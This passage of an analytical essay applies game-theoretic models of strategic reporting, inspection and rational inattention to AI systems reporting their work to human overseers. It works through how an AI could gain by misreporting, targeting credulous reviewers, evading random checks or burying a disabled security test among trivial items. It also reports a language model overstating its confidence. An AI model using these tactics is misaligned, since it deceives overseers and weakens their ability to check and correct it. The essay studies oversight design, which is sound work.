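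Honesty isn't the best promise an AI could make, however. If it could bind itself to any reporting rule, it would add exactly b. Credulous overseers would then rely on the work as much as it wants, strategic ones would subtract b and learn the truth, and its loss would be (1 − α)b², lower than under honesty at every positive α. (Kartik and colleagues also mention equilibria with partial pooling, in which the AI may do better and strategic overseers worse than in the table.)

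The threshold of one half applies to an AI that cares about each overseer's reliance separately. An AI that cares only about the average response to a single report gets the average it wants at any positive α, so misreporting beats honesty for it however few of its readers are credulous. Each credulous reader loses b²/α², which is 100 when b = 0.1 and α = 0.01. A developer's published safety report, read by a whole market, seems closer to this case than a coding agent's note to one reviewer. Kartik and colleagues conclude that if all investors were strategic, a bank would gain by separating its research analysts from its investment bankers, because the conflict of interest would only make its advice less informative. If some investors are credulous, they conclude, the bank may prefer to keep the conflict, and a rule requiring separation would protect those investors.

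### What each side loses on a bounded scale

On a scale from 0 to 1, with b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the agent overstates the quality of any work worth less than 0.76 by 0.2 and reports "1" for anything better. The losses below are calculated from Ottaviani and Squintani's payoff formulas, not taken from their paper, so the steps are shown for readers to check.

- A strategic overseer makes no error below 0.76. Above it she knows only the interval, whose width is 0.24, and her expected loss is 0.24³/12, or about 0.001.
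- A credulous overseer relies 0.2 too much on 76 percent of tasks, which contributes 0.76 × 0.04 = 0.030. On the rest she relies fully, which adds 0.24³/3, or about 0.005, for a total of 0.035.
- The AI loses 0.01 on average below the cut-off and, as it turns out, 0.01 on average above it, so its expected loss is 0.010.

If all overseers are strategic, each loses 0.031 and the AI loses 0.041. Making half of them credulous cuts the AI's loss by three quarters, to 0.010, and almost eliminates the loss of those who remain strategic. The credulous overseers lose only a little more than each overseer did when all were strategic. The AI would also lose 0.010 if it reported honestly and were believed, so the break-even share of credulous overseers is again one half.

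The same calculation for other shares gives a fuller picture.

| Credulous share α | Strategic overseer's loss | Credulous overseer's loss | Average overseer's loss | AI's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none present | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.0003 |
| 0.75 | 0.0004 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 0 (two intervals) | 0.031 | none present | 0.031 | 0.041 |

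Every loss falls as the share of credulous overseers rises. Ottaviani and Squintani prove the general version for overseers. Credulous and strategic overseers both do better when this share is larger, and an overseer in a wholly credulous population does better than one in a wholly strategic population.

A credulous overseer does better here than a strategic overseer in a strategic population because she in effect lets the AI decide. The AI chooses reliance x + b, or full reliance if x + b is above 1, so her error is never more than b. The strategic overseer makes her own decision but hears only "high" or "low", and with b = 0.1 she loses more from that vagueness than she would from the bias. Ottaviani and Squintani take the comparison from Dessein's work on delegation in organisations. They add that the overseer could do slightly better still if she could commit in advance to believe every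 report but never to rely on the work beyond 1 − b. In the example, a ceiling of 0.9 would reduce her loss from 0.0093 to 0.0087.

The result holds only if the bias b is moderate, although Ottaviani and Squintani state it without this limit. A wholly credulous population loses b² − ⅔b³ per overseer. Once b exceeds about a third of the scale, this is more than the 0.083 that an overseer loses by ignoring all reports.

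### Why teaching suspicion can backfire

According to Ottaviani and Squintani, trying to protect credulous overseers by warning them that the AI has reasons to exaggerate has a perverse effect, because it makes the reports less informative.

Suppose that 75 overseers in 100 are credulous and that a course makes 25 of them strategic. The credulous share falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and inflation rises from 0.13 to 0.2. The loss for each of the 50 who are still credulous rises from 0.016 to 0.035. The 25 who were strategic all along also lose more, because the AI now reports "1" for a wider range of work. Only the 25 who took the course gain, with their loss falling from 0.016 to 0.001. The average loss rises from 0.012 to 0.018.

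With more teaching, even the overseers who took the course can end up worse off than when everyone was credulous. If nine in ten overseers learn to be suspicious, the revealing equilibrium no longer exists on this scale with b = 0.1. If the agent then falls back on the two-interval language, every overseer loses 0.031, whether or not she took the course, compared with 0.009 before any teaching.

Yet each overseer has a good private reason to learn to be strategic. Doing so reduces her loss by about 0.009 when all her colleagues are credulous, by 0.034 when half are, and by 0.083 when 30% are. The benefit grows as others learn, so if learning takes effort, more overseers will come to find it worthwhile.

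The naive-receiver models leave this decision out, since they treat α as fixed. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, model a similar decision in contracting. A monopolist designs contracts for consumers who mispredict their own future behaviour, such as borrowers who expect to repay early and then don't. Each consumer can make an effort to understand the mistake, and does so if the contract would otherwise hurt them enough. The firm therefore limits how deeply it exploits naive consumers, because deeper exploitation leaves fewer of them. Balzer and Young show that a programme to teach consumers about their mistake can weaken this restraint. If it reaches mainly people who find learning easy, it teaches those who would have learned in response to a worse contract. The remaining naive consumers are unlikely to react, so the firm may exploit them so much more deeply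 that consumers as a whole are worse off.

The mechanism differs from the one in the reporting game, where nobody chooses the amount of inflation to keep overseers credulous. But in both models, the teaching harms the people it doesn't reach, and the number of people who have become sophisticated is little evidence of whether the teaching helped.

Reducing the AI's bias has no such side effect. If b falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while half of the overseers are credulous, a credulous overseer's loss falls from 0.035 to 0.009 and a strategic one's from 0.001 to 0.0001. Ottaviani and Squintani find that widening the gap in knowledge, by enlarging the range of possible states while b and α stay the same, makes strategic overseers better off and credulous ones worse off, because the AI can inflate by the full b/α over a larger part of the range.

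### An AI that always wants approval

All of these results depend on the AI disliking overshooting, but an agent that scores a point whenever an overseer approves its work has no reason to avoid overshooting.

In a simple example, an overseer can only approve or reject an AI's work, which is good with probability p = 0.2. She gains 1 by approving good work, loses 1 by approving bad work and gets nothing if she rejects, so a strategic overseer approves only if she thinks the work is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The AI knows whether the work is good, reports "good" or "bad", and wants approval either way.

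When its work is bad, the AI wins a credulous overseer's approval by claiming "good" and gets nothing by admitting the work is bad, so it always claims "good". Strategic overseers learn nothing from the claim, still put the chance of good work at 0.2, and reject. The AI therefore wins approval only when the overseer is credulous, which happens with probability α. If the AI were bound to report honestly, every overseer would approve good work and reject bad work, and the AI would win approval with probability p, the chance that its work is good.

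In this game, misreporting beats committed honesty whenever the share of credulous overseers, α, is greater than the share of work that is good, p. This can happen even if credulous overseers are a minority. If 30 percent of overseers are credulous and 20 percent of the work is good, the AI gets 30 approvals per 100 tasks by always claiming the work is good and 20 by being honest. The less often the work is good, the smaller the credulous share needed for misreporting to be worthwhile. If the work is good often enough for strategic overseers to approve it without any report, say 60 percent of the time, always claiming it is good wins approval every time, even when no overseer is credulous.

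The three questions have different answers here too. The AI gains from one more false "good" report as long as at least one overseer might believe it. Its payoff rises one for one with α. But with α = 0.1, the AI wins approval on 10 percent of tasks, half of what it would win with a reputation for honesty, and it cannot get that reputation just by reporting honestly today.

As in the squared-loss model, the AI can do better than promise complete honesty. It could commit to claiming "good" for all good work and a quarter of the bad. Half of the work it called good would then be good, which is just enough for a strategic overseer to approve it, and the AI would get approval on 40 percent of tasks. Always claiming "good" beats this promise only if more than 40 percent of overseers are credulous. When receivers are rational, commitment almost always has this kind of value. *Commitment and Randomization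 in Communication* (2024) finds that, with many possible states, commitment helps the sender whenever cheap talk doesn't already get it its ideal outcome, apart from a vanishing share of cases.

If the AI is honest, each overseer gains 0.2 per task. If it always claims "good", a strategic overseer gets 0 and a credulous one gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Unlike in the squared-loss model, credulous overseers don't benefit strategic ones, because the AI has no reason to vary its report with the quality of the work. Teaching suspicion also has no perverse effect here. An overseer who learns it goes from −0.6 to 0, the other overseers' payoffs don't change, and the AI loses her approval.

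Which model applies therefore matters more than the exact value of α. With squared losses, both sides want reliance to follow quality, so better information benefits both. Where interests are opposed, the AI gains at the overseer's expense. In the persuasion model of *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), the expected payoffs of sender and receiver have the same sum whether or not the receiver is naive, so any naivety that helps the sender hurts the receiver.

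### Costs and reputations as a restraint

If overshooting doesn't restrain the AI, something else might. *Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) studies a government that always wants more support and inflates a public signal of its performance, at a cost that grows the more it inflates the signal. Some citizens believe that manipulation is impossible. The others know how much manipulation there is, but they want both to judge the government correctly and to act as their fellow citizens do.

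Because of this wish to conform, informed citizens partly act as if they believed the lie. If a quarter of citizens are fully credulous and conformity has three times the weight of accuracy, Little's formula implies that informed citizens respond to the inflation 43 percent as strongly as credulous ones, and the whole population 57 percent as strongly. Little also finds that when the credulous believe everything, the government's choice of inflation depends only on its cost, not on how many credulous citizens there are.

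Suppose that inflating the signal by m lowers the government's payoff by m²/2. The government will inflate by 1, losing one half and gaining support equal to the population's average response. Lying therefore beats a believed promise of honesty only if that response is above one half. Without conformity, this would take a credulous majority, but with the weights given above, a credulous quarter is enough. An overseer who hesitates to reject what her colleagues have approved is in much the same position as Little's informed citizens, so counting only the people who believe an AI's reports would understate what the AI gains from those reports.

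The prospect of losing the overseer's trust may also restrain misreporting. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model a user who can do a task herself or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, reports one or the other, and earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. She sees the result only if she delegates, and then uses what she has learned in a second round.

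Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would put a failure after a "high" report down to bad luck, so a false "high" would cost the agent nothing. How much it bluffs depends on its reputation:

- An agent whose reputation would survive a failure reports "high" every time.
- If one failure would end the user's trust, an agent that cares enough about the present fee still reports "high" every time. A more patient one bluffs on only some of the tasks it will probably fail, and it bluffs more often the more the user trusts it.

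Reputation therefore restrains an agent least where the user is most trusting.

Arghal and colleagues also quantify the loss from misreporting, using the rule a language model followed when reporting in this game. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on nearly all of those it had been told it would probably complete. A user who takes these reports at face value loses 68 percent of what she would have gained with an honest agent. A user who knows the reporting rule still suffers 71 percent of that loss. She can't correct the reports by subtraction, as she could with a number inflated by b/α, because the model uses the same word for both kinds of task.

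Excessive suspicion can also hurt the user. When all agents are strategic, a credulous user does worse than she would with no agent if fewer than 64 percent of them are able. But if more than 73 percent are able, she does better than a sophisticated user whose mistaken beliefs about the population lead her to reject too many agents that deserve the work. These figures are limited because the language model was reporting to a fully rational user. They measure what a credulous person loses by reading reports meant for a sceptic, and an AI that expected credulous readers might report differently.

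### When the AI can tell who is credulous

So far the AI has known only what share of overseers are credulous. An AI that talks to the same people every day may learn which of them check its claims. It could then report x + b only to the credulous ones and get exactly the reliance it wants from them.

In the squared-loss model, credulous overseers do better when the AI can identify them. Each loses about b² instead of b²/α², because the AI no longer has to exaggerate for the sake of the strategic overseers. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.5 on the bounded scale, her loss falls from 0.035 to 0.009. Strategic overseers do worse. If they know that the AI has identified them, they are back in the ordinary cheap-talk game with its two intervals, and their loss rises from 0.001 to 0.031. The AI's expected loss roughly doubles, from 0.010 to 0.021, because its uncertainty about who was reading had made its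 reports credible.

Strategic overseers lose their protection if they don't know that the AI can tell them apart from credulous ones. They keep subtracting 0.2, so the AI reports x + 0.1 to credulous overseers and x + 0.3 to strategic ones. The AI gets its optimal level of reliance from both, as long as the higher number stays within the range that strategic overseers still decode. Strategic overseers then rely 0.1 too much on average, which can't happen in equilibrium.

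In the approve-or-reject game, being able to recognise credulous overseers does not by itself help the AI, because strategic overseers reject its claims either way. It does help if strategic overseers can hold the AI to honesty, for example by auditing its reports to them. An AI that is honest with strategic overseers and always claims "good" to credulous ones wins approval with probability α + (1 − α)p. With α = 0.3 and p = 0.2 this is 0.44, compared with 0.3 for misreporting to everyone and 0.2 for honesty towards everyone. The mixed policy beats both at any credulous share between 0 and 1. Credulous overseers still get −0.6 per task, and the strategic overseers, who are best placed to notice the misreporting, see only honest reports.

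Research on consumer markets suggests that targeting can do harm. In *Naïveté-based discrimination*, Heidhues and Koszegi examine firms that use outside information about which customers are naive. Knowing that a customer is naive makes a firm more willing to create inefficiency to exploit her mistakes. They find that the practice never makes some people better off without hurting others, can make some worse off without benefiting anyone, and often lowers total welfare. Credulous overseers gain in the squared-loss model because the AI dislikes overshooting, but a firm that profits from each further mistake has no such dislike.

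### When the AI can make overseers credulous

An AI might also try to raise the share of overseers who are credulous. In the working paper *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers*, Zhou (2022) lets the sender increase the probability that a receiver believes it, at a cost that rises at an increasing rate. The motivating example is advertising, where techniques such as product placement in television programmes can make viewers less sceptical.

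Suppose strategic overseers can see how much effort the AI puts into being believed. On the endless scale, with a credulous share α, the AI loses ((1 − α)/α)b² plus a loss from the effort itself. Raising α reduces the first loss at the rate b²/α², so the AI raises α until the loss from effort grows at the same rate. With b = 0.1 and 80 percent of overseers credulous, one more percentage point reduces the first loss by about 0.00016. Zhou shows that a fully revealing equilibrium can exist when effort is visible in this way, and that strategic overseers benefit from it. The equilibrium also requires the AI's total loss, including the loss from effort, to be at most b². This can hold only if more than half of the overseers end up credulous, for the same reason that misreporting beats committed honesty only above one half.

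Full revelation breaks down if strategic overseers can't see the AI's effort to make people credulous. Suppose they expect the AI to have made many people credulous, and decode its reports accordingly. The AI can then secretly make nobody credulous and send the report that normally goes with quality x + b. Every overseer decodes the report and relies on the AI exactly as much as it wants, and there are no credulous overseers to rely on it too much. Strategic overseers foresee this, so they won't hold that expectation. Zhou concludes that a sender whose efforts are invisible would create no naive receivers, and that its reports would reveal at most which interval the quality falls in.

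An AI that could secretly make people credulous would thus choose not to. This result is surprising but fragile. It holds because credulous overseers are a burden to an AI that dislikes overshooting. In the approve-or-reject game, however, when strategic overseers would reject the work, each additional credulous overseer adds one approval. The AI gains by making overseers credulous until the effort needed for the next one outweighs the value of her approval, and it gains just as much whether or not anyone can see that effort. With p = 0.2, the payoff of each overseer it makes credulous falls from 0 to −0.6.

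## What happens when the overseer cannot check every report?

An overseer can distrust an AI completely and still accept most of its false claims, because she has time to check only a few of them. This differs from credulity, where the overseer sees no reason to check. An inattentive overseer may know exactly how the AI slants its reports and still approve them unread, so teaching her to be suspicious would not help.

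### The inspection game

Suppose a coding agent can do a task properly or take a shortcut, and reports the task as done either way. The overseer can check the work or accept the report without checking. This is an inspection game, the standard model of law enforcement, with the AI as the possible offender. If the AI makes a false claim, it gains g if the overseer accepts the claim and loses P if she checks. The overseer loses c whenever she checks and L when she accepts a false claim, where L is greater than c.

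| | Overseer checks | Overseer accepts unread |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports honestly | AI 0, overseer −c | AI 0, overseer 0 |
| AI makes a false claim | AI −P, overseer −c | AI g, overseer −L |

In the only equilibrium, the overseer and the AI both randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. No pair of fixed choices is stable. The AI would always be honest if the overseer always checked, so she would be wasting her time. But if she never checked, the AI would always take the shortcut, and she would do better to check.

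If she checks a share q of the reports, a false claim earns the AI on average

(1 − q)g − qP

which equals the zero it gets from honesty when q = g/(g + P). If a share m of the reports are false, accepting one unread costs her mL on average and checking it costs c, so she is indifferent when m = c/L. With g = 1 and P = 4, she checks 20 percent of reports. If a check costs her 1 and a missed false claim costs her 20, then 5 percent of reports are false.

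Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the same rates for police and offenders. The paradox in their title is that each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the AI's penalty from 4 to 8 leaves false claims at 5 percent and reduces the share of reports the overseer checks from 20 percent to 11 percent. False claims become rarer only if checking takes less effort or if the overseer loses more by missing one. An employee who bears half of the loss from a bad merge will therefore tolerate twice as many bad merges as someone who bears all of it.

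In this equilibrium, the AI earns the same average payoff from false claims as from honesty. The overseer loses c per report, the same amount she would lose by checking every one.

### A threshold for attention

She would do better if she could commit to a checking rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an inspector who does this by leaving the decision to a roulette wheel or a similar device whose odds the other side can verify. The paper credits the idea of such a leading inspector to earlier work by Maschler. With the costs above, different fixed rates give these results.

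| Share of reports checked | AI's average gain from a false claim | Share of reports that are false | Overseer's loss per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | all | 20.00 |
| 10% | 0.50 | all | 18.10 |
| 19% | 0.05 | all | 16.39 |
| 21% | −0.05 | none | 0.21 |
| 100% | −4.00 | none | 1.00 |

Checking reports prevents most of the overseer's loss only once she checks often enough to deter false claims. Checking 19 percent of reports instead of none reduces her loss by less than a fifth, because those checks catch some false claims but don't deter any. Raising the rate to 21 percent eliminates almost all of the remaining loss.

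If an overseer has time to check only 10 percent of reports, the AI always misreports. She believes none of its reports, yet she loses nearly as much as a credulous overseer who never checks. But if the penalty P exceeds 9, the threshold falls below 10 percent and she can reach it. A harsher penalty may therefore be decisive against false claims when the overseer has too little time to check, although it does not reduce them when she has time to spare.

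The overseer could also give the AI fewer tasks. In the game, she accepts every report she doesn't check, which is odd if she knows the claims are false. If she has 100 tasks and time for ten checks, giving the AI only 50 tasks lets her check a fifth of its reports instead of a tenth.

Real checks also miss things. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models this with a probability λ that an inspection catches a violator. For the coding agent, the threshold becomes g/(g + P) divided by λ. If a check catches a shortcut half the time, the overseer has to check 40 percent of reports instead of 20 percent. If it catches a shortcut less than a fifth of the time, even checking every report won't deter the AI. This is a particular worry for evaluators who see only part of what the AI did.

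### Checks that adapt and checks that don't

When both sides learn by trial and error, false claims may never settle at a stable rate. Once false claims become rare, the overseer stops finding any and checks less, and false claims come back. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that large populations of inspectors and offenders who imitate whoever is doing better repeat this cycle indefinitely. In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycle, and high penalties then make offending more likely to die out. But this effect disappears when inspectors are very few compared with the people they inspect. In that case, they find that offending takes over completely if it starts out rare, below the share c/L at which inspections break even. A few overseers watching many AI agents with excellent records would seem to fit that description, though people and training algorithms don't learn only by imitation.

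*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the game between two AIs, a "solver" that answers and an "auditor" that decides whether to flag the answer. The auditor is also penalized for false alarms, which raises the equilibrium share of bad answers. If the auditor loses 1 by checking and gains 20 by catching a bad answer, the share is 5 percent, as before. If it loses another 5 by flagging a good answer, the paper's formula gives 24 percent, because the auditor needs to expect many more bad answers before flagging is worthwhile.

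Because the two learners do not generally converge to the mixed equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards during training. An outer algorithm tries different reward schedules and favours those whose results a human principal would value most. The aim was to hold the learners near a point where the solver is honest and the auditor rarely has to act. That point is not an equilibrium, so the algorithm has to keep adjusting the rewards to keep them near it. In a small coding pipeline built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, this method reduced hallucinations by 52 percent compared with the best alternative they tried.

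A fixed audit protocol avoids the problem more simply, because it doesn't relax when reports improve. If the auditor checks claims at random, an agent has to be careful with all of them because it doesn't know which ones will be picked. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents submitted explanations made up of separately checkable claims. Random spot-checks of a few claims kept safety close to the level under full audits, and under strict punishment the rate of failed audits fell to 17 percent.

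### When reading costs effort

A check in the inspection game is all or nothing, but people can read a report more or less closely. How the AI writes the report affects how closely they read it. In economic models of rational inattention, the receiver decides how much to take in by weighing the effort against the value of a better decision.

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, model a sender with private information and a receiver for whom paying attention takes effort. Suppose that merging a piece of code is worth s to the overseer, which may be negative, and leaving it out is worth 0. The AI chooses in advance what it will disclose for each value of s. The overseer then chooses how closely to read the disclosure, and absorbing more information takes more effort. Because of this effort, she never reads closely enough to rule out mistakes.

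The first case is an AI that wants exactly the decision the overseer would want, but doesn't count her effort. If reading were effortless, the AI would tell her everything. When reading takes effort, full disclosure is generally not best. The AI should give full details when the stakes are low, with s near zero, and otherwise give a plain recommendation that doesn't distinguish moderately important cases from very important ones. Because a "merge" might concern something vital, she reads it with care and makes fewer mistakes in the moderate cases. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, explains that this increases both her total attention and the quality of her decisions.

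Earlier slides by Bloedel and Segal (2019), *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, show two cases where the argument does not hold. If the receiver has a fixed amount of attention, a sender who shares her interests should always disclose everything, since she can ignore whatever she doesn't need and no report can increase that amount. An overseer with exactly one hour to spend therefore gains nothing from an AI that withholds information, whereas one who could be induced to spend two hours might. Full disclosure is also best if there are only two possible states.

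All of this requires the AI to commit to its disclosure rule. Without commitment, even an AI that agrees with the overseer about every merge has a reason to exaggerate, because overstating the stakes makes her read more carefully. She discounts the exaggeration, so the AI can tell her at most whether s is positive or negative. In the standard cheap-talk model, an AI with no bias can report exactly what it knows. Here the AI has no bias about the decision either, but it wants more of her attention than she would choose to give, so it cannot communicate precisely, for much the same reason as before.

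### Burying the bad news

An AI that simply wants its code merged may use detail to mislead the overseer. Bloedel and Segal find that such a sender may provide detailed information about the cases where it and the receiver disagree, to distract her and induce mistakes. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, reaches a similar result for a firm legally required to disclose its product's defects. The firm's disclosure is entirely true, but it includes so many irrelevant facts that the customer misses the defects.

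An AI told to list every shortcut it took could respond in the same way, mentioning the disabled security test as item 31 of 60, between two renamed variables. An auditor who compared the list with the facts would find no misreport. Persson also considers rules that require a simple format, and finds that the firm may respond by making the product itself more complicated, so that no simple description covers enough of it to affect the decision. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to write code that nobody can summarise.

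Interested senders may hide good news as well as bad. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) studies a sender who wants one particular action from a receiver who must make an effort to learn anything. In the paper's applications, the sender does best by censoring the favourable states.

### When leaving things out improves the decision

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) find in *Attention Management* that full information from a well-meaning sender is best in every situation only if there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the receiver may spend her effort on the wrong one, and the sender can redirect it by withholding some information.

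*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The correct answer to each question is "true" (1), "false" (−1) or "uncertain" (0). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses points equal to the square of the error. Learning takes effort, in proportion to a parameter κ times the squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after. The teacher cares only about the exam result.

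Suppose there are 24 questions, eight of each kind. At κ = 0.685, a student who has access to all the answers doesn't learn them all. The useful fact that takes the least effort to learn about each question is which extreme to rule out, so the student marks 12 questions "not false" and answers ⅔, and marks the other 12 "not true" and answers −⅔. The squared errors add up to about 5.3.

Now suppose the teacher relabels one of the true answers and one of the false ones as "uncertain", without saying which. The lesson is now slightly wrong, but just worth learning in full. The student answers 1 on seven questions, −1 on seven and 0 on the other ten. Only the two relabelled questions are answered wrongly, for a total error of 2. The teacher misreports those two answers, but a student who knows the teacher's rule isn't misled on average.

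How the teacher should distort the lesson depends on the cost of attention. When the three answers are equally common, the formulas of Lipnowski and colleagues give the following pattern:

- Up to κ = 0.5, the teacher should disclose everything.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.86, the teacher should downplay, calling some extreme answers uncertain.
- Between 0.86 and 2, the teacher should exaggerate, calling uncertain answers true or false. At κ = 1, for instance, labelling all eight uncertain answers "true" gives a total error of 4, still better than 5.3.
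- Above 2, the student won't learn anything, whatever the teacher does.

The simplified lesson is better only for the student's exam result. A student with all the answers could have learned the simplified version but chose not to because it wasn't worth the effort. Counting that effort, the simplified lesson leaves the student worse off. This may be acceptable in AI oversight, where a bad merge usually harms more people than just the reviewer, but the AI would be overruling the reviewer's own judgment of how hard to work.

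Bloedel and Segal's attention cost is the effort of deciphering what the sender wrote, which suits a report in prose. In the exam example, it is the effort of learning about the world from available data, which suits an overseer working through logs and test results.

### An assistant that shares the overseer's goals

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study this question for AI assistants in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. In the partially observable version, each may see only part of the world. Emmons and colleagues say that the assistant's action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and given her strictly more information.

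They also say that a human "observes naively" if her behaviour is a best response to some assistant that never takes interfering actions. For example, she reads a thermometer showing 37 degrees as evidence that it is 37 degrees, and doesn't wonder whether the assistant set it to convey something. This resembles credulity, except that she takes what she observes at face value, not only what the assistant says.

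A credulous human can do very well with an assistant that hides information. In one example, she lists the available versions of CUDA, a software package, and must pick one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software and can remove entries from the list, but it can't send her a message. Its best policy is to remove every incompatible version. She wrongly believes the removed versions are unavailable, picks any of the rest, and gets a working installation.

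The assistant has no reason to hide anything from the human if it can tell her what it knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited channel to the human, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. They add that real communication takes time and that people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other. In a more troubling example from the same paper, an assistant serves the human's interests by showing her something false. It makes a choice between two similar computers look like a choice between two different kinds, to find out which kind she prefers.

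### The noisy overseer

Their third reason for interference can arise even when neither side has private information. It applies when the human is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best option. For any positive β, she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

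In the example, she has to run a command with one of two flags. One flag is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which identifies the better flag and shows how much better it is, or a short summary, which only identifies the better flag. The calculation below uses β = 1.

- After the manual page, she faces a gap of 7 half of the time and chooses correctly with probability 0.999. The other half of the time the gap is 1, and she chooses correctly with probability only 0.73. Her average payoff is ½(7 × 0.999) + ½(1 × 0.73), or about 3.86.
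- After the summary, the better flag is worth 4 on average. She chooses it with probability 0.98, for an average payoff of about 3.93.

A perfect chooser would get 4, so the summary roughly halves what she loses through mistakes. An assistant that shares her goals will therefore withhold the manual page. Her choices depend only on β times the payoffs, so the example can be made to work for any positive β by rescaling the payoffs. Emmons and colleagues use this argument to prove that the incentive to withhold information can arise at every level of noise.

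However, with the payoffs fixed, the summary helps the human only if they are fairly careful. The row for β = 1 is from the paper, and the other rows are calculated with the same formula.

| β | Payoff with the manual page | Payoff with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

Emmons and colleagues prove that in a single decision, withholding never helps a human whose β is close enough to zero. Such a noisy chooser benefits a good deal from learning that a gap is large, because she then takes more care when it matters most. The result is counterintuitive, since one would expect the most error-prone person to need the most protection.

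The example is a weaker illustration of information overload than it first appears. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual page as long and easy to misread, but its length doesn't enter the formula. She makes the extra mistakes because she is told that the stakes are low and gets careless. The summary works by hiding the stakes, much as Bloedel and Segal's sender hides them by giving the same recommendation in moderate and vital cases. Someone who reliably picks the better flag once she knows which it is, even when little is at stake, would gain nothing from the summary.

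An aligned AI can therefore also have reason to obscure. An omission is weak evidence about an AI's goals, and so is a lot of detail, which can be candour or an attempt to bury something. The reason for an omission is more informative. In the flags example, the missing fact never changes which option is best. If it did, a careful enough overseer would do better with the fact, and an assistant with her goals would tell her. The benefit of omitting it also doesn't depend on secrecy, because the human in the calculation knows that she is getting a summary. An assistant that shares her goals can say that it is a summary without losing the benefit, whereas the firm in Persson's model would defeat its own purpose by pointing out which disclosure matters.

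Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show users when interference occurs and let them override it. A label would not hinder the assistant in the flags example, but it would stop the faked choice between computers from working. The override is harder to judge, because the student in the exam example would use it, learn less, and get a worse result.

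## Do people in laboratory games believe more than theory says they should?

Economists test the cheap-talk model by paying volunteers to play it. The experimenter knows what each sender knew, so she can measure how far the messages departed from the truth and how far receivers followed them. Economists usually find overcommunication, meaning that senders reveal more, and receivers believe more, than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

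### A game with five numbers

An influential design comes from Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, the working paper behind the journal article Cai and Wang (2006). In each round a computer drew a state from the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender sent one of the five numbers as a message, or had the computer pick one at random from a chosen set. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. For state s, action a and bias b, the points were

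- receiver: 110 − 10·|s − a|^1.4
- sender: 110 − 10·|s + b − a|^1.4

Receivers did best when their action matched the state, and senders did best when that action exceeded the state by b. Both sides knew b, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. The players, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles, changed roles at random and never met the same partner twice. After each round they saw the state, the message, the action and both payoffs.

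With a bias of 0.5, theory allows full honesty, because claiming the next number up would push the action higher than even the sender wants. With 1.2, the sender can reveal only whether the state is in {1, 3} or {5, 7, 9}, and with 2, only whether it is 1 or something higher. With 4, which is half the length of the scale, only babbling is possible, so the receiver should choose 5 whatever the message. Each cell in the table gives the predicted correlation, followed by the one Cai and Wang observed.

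| Bias b | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

As Crawford and Sobel predicted, the correlations between states, messages and actions all fell as the bias grew. But at biases of 1.2 and above, messages tracked the state more closely than theory allows, and actions tracked messages more closely too. Even so, at biases of 1.2 and 2, actions tracked the state slightly less closely than in equilibrium, because senders and receivers often attached different meanings to the same message.

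Average payoffs showed little of this. With a bias of 1.2, senders earned 88.8 points per round against a predicted 89.5, and receivers earned 93.5 against 95.4. With a bias of 4, the average over both roles was 51.4 against a predicted 50.5, but points shifted from receivers to senders. Senders earned 36.9 points, 7.4 more than predicted, and receivers earned 65.8, 5.8 fewer than predicted.

### How much exaggeration gets through

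The messages sent at a bias of 4, where they should have meant nothing, show where the receivers' points went.

| Message | Times sent | Average state | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.87 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.75 | 4.09 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.25 | 4.29 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.07 | 4.79 |
| 9 | 332 | 5.96 | 6.61 |

After a message of 5, the average state was 3.25. Many senders who held a 1 had added their bias of 4. Receivers discounted the message, but only to 4.29.

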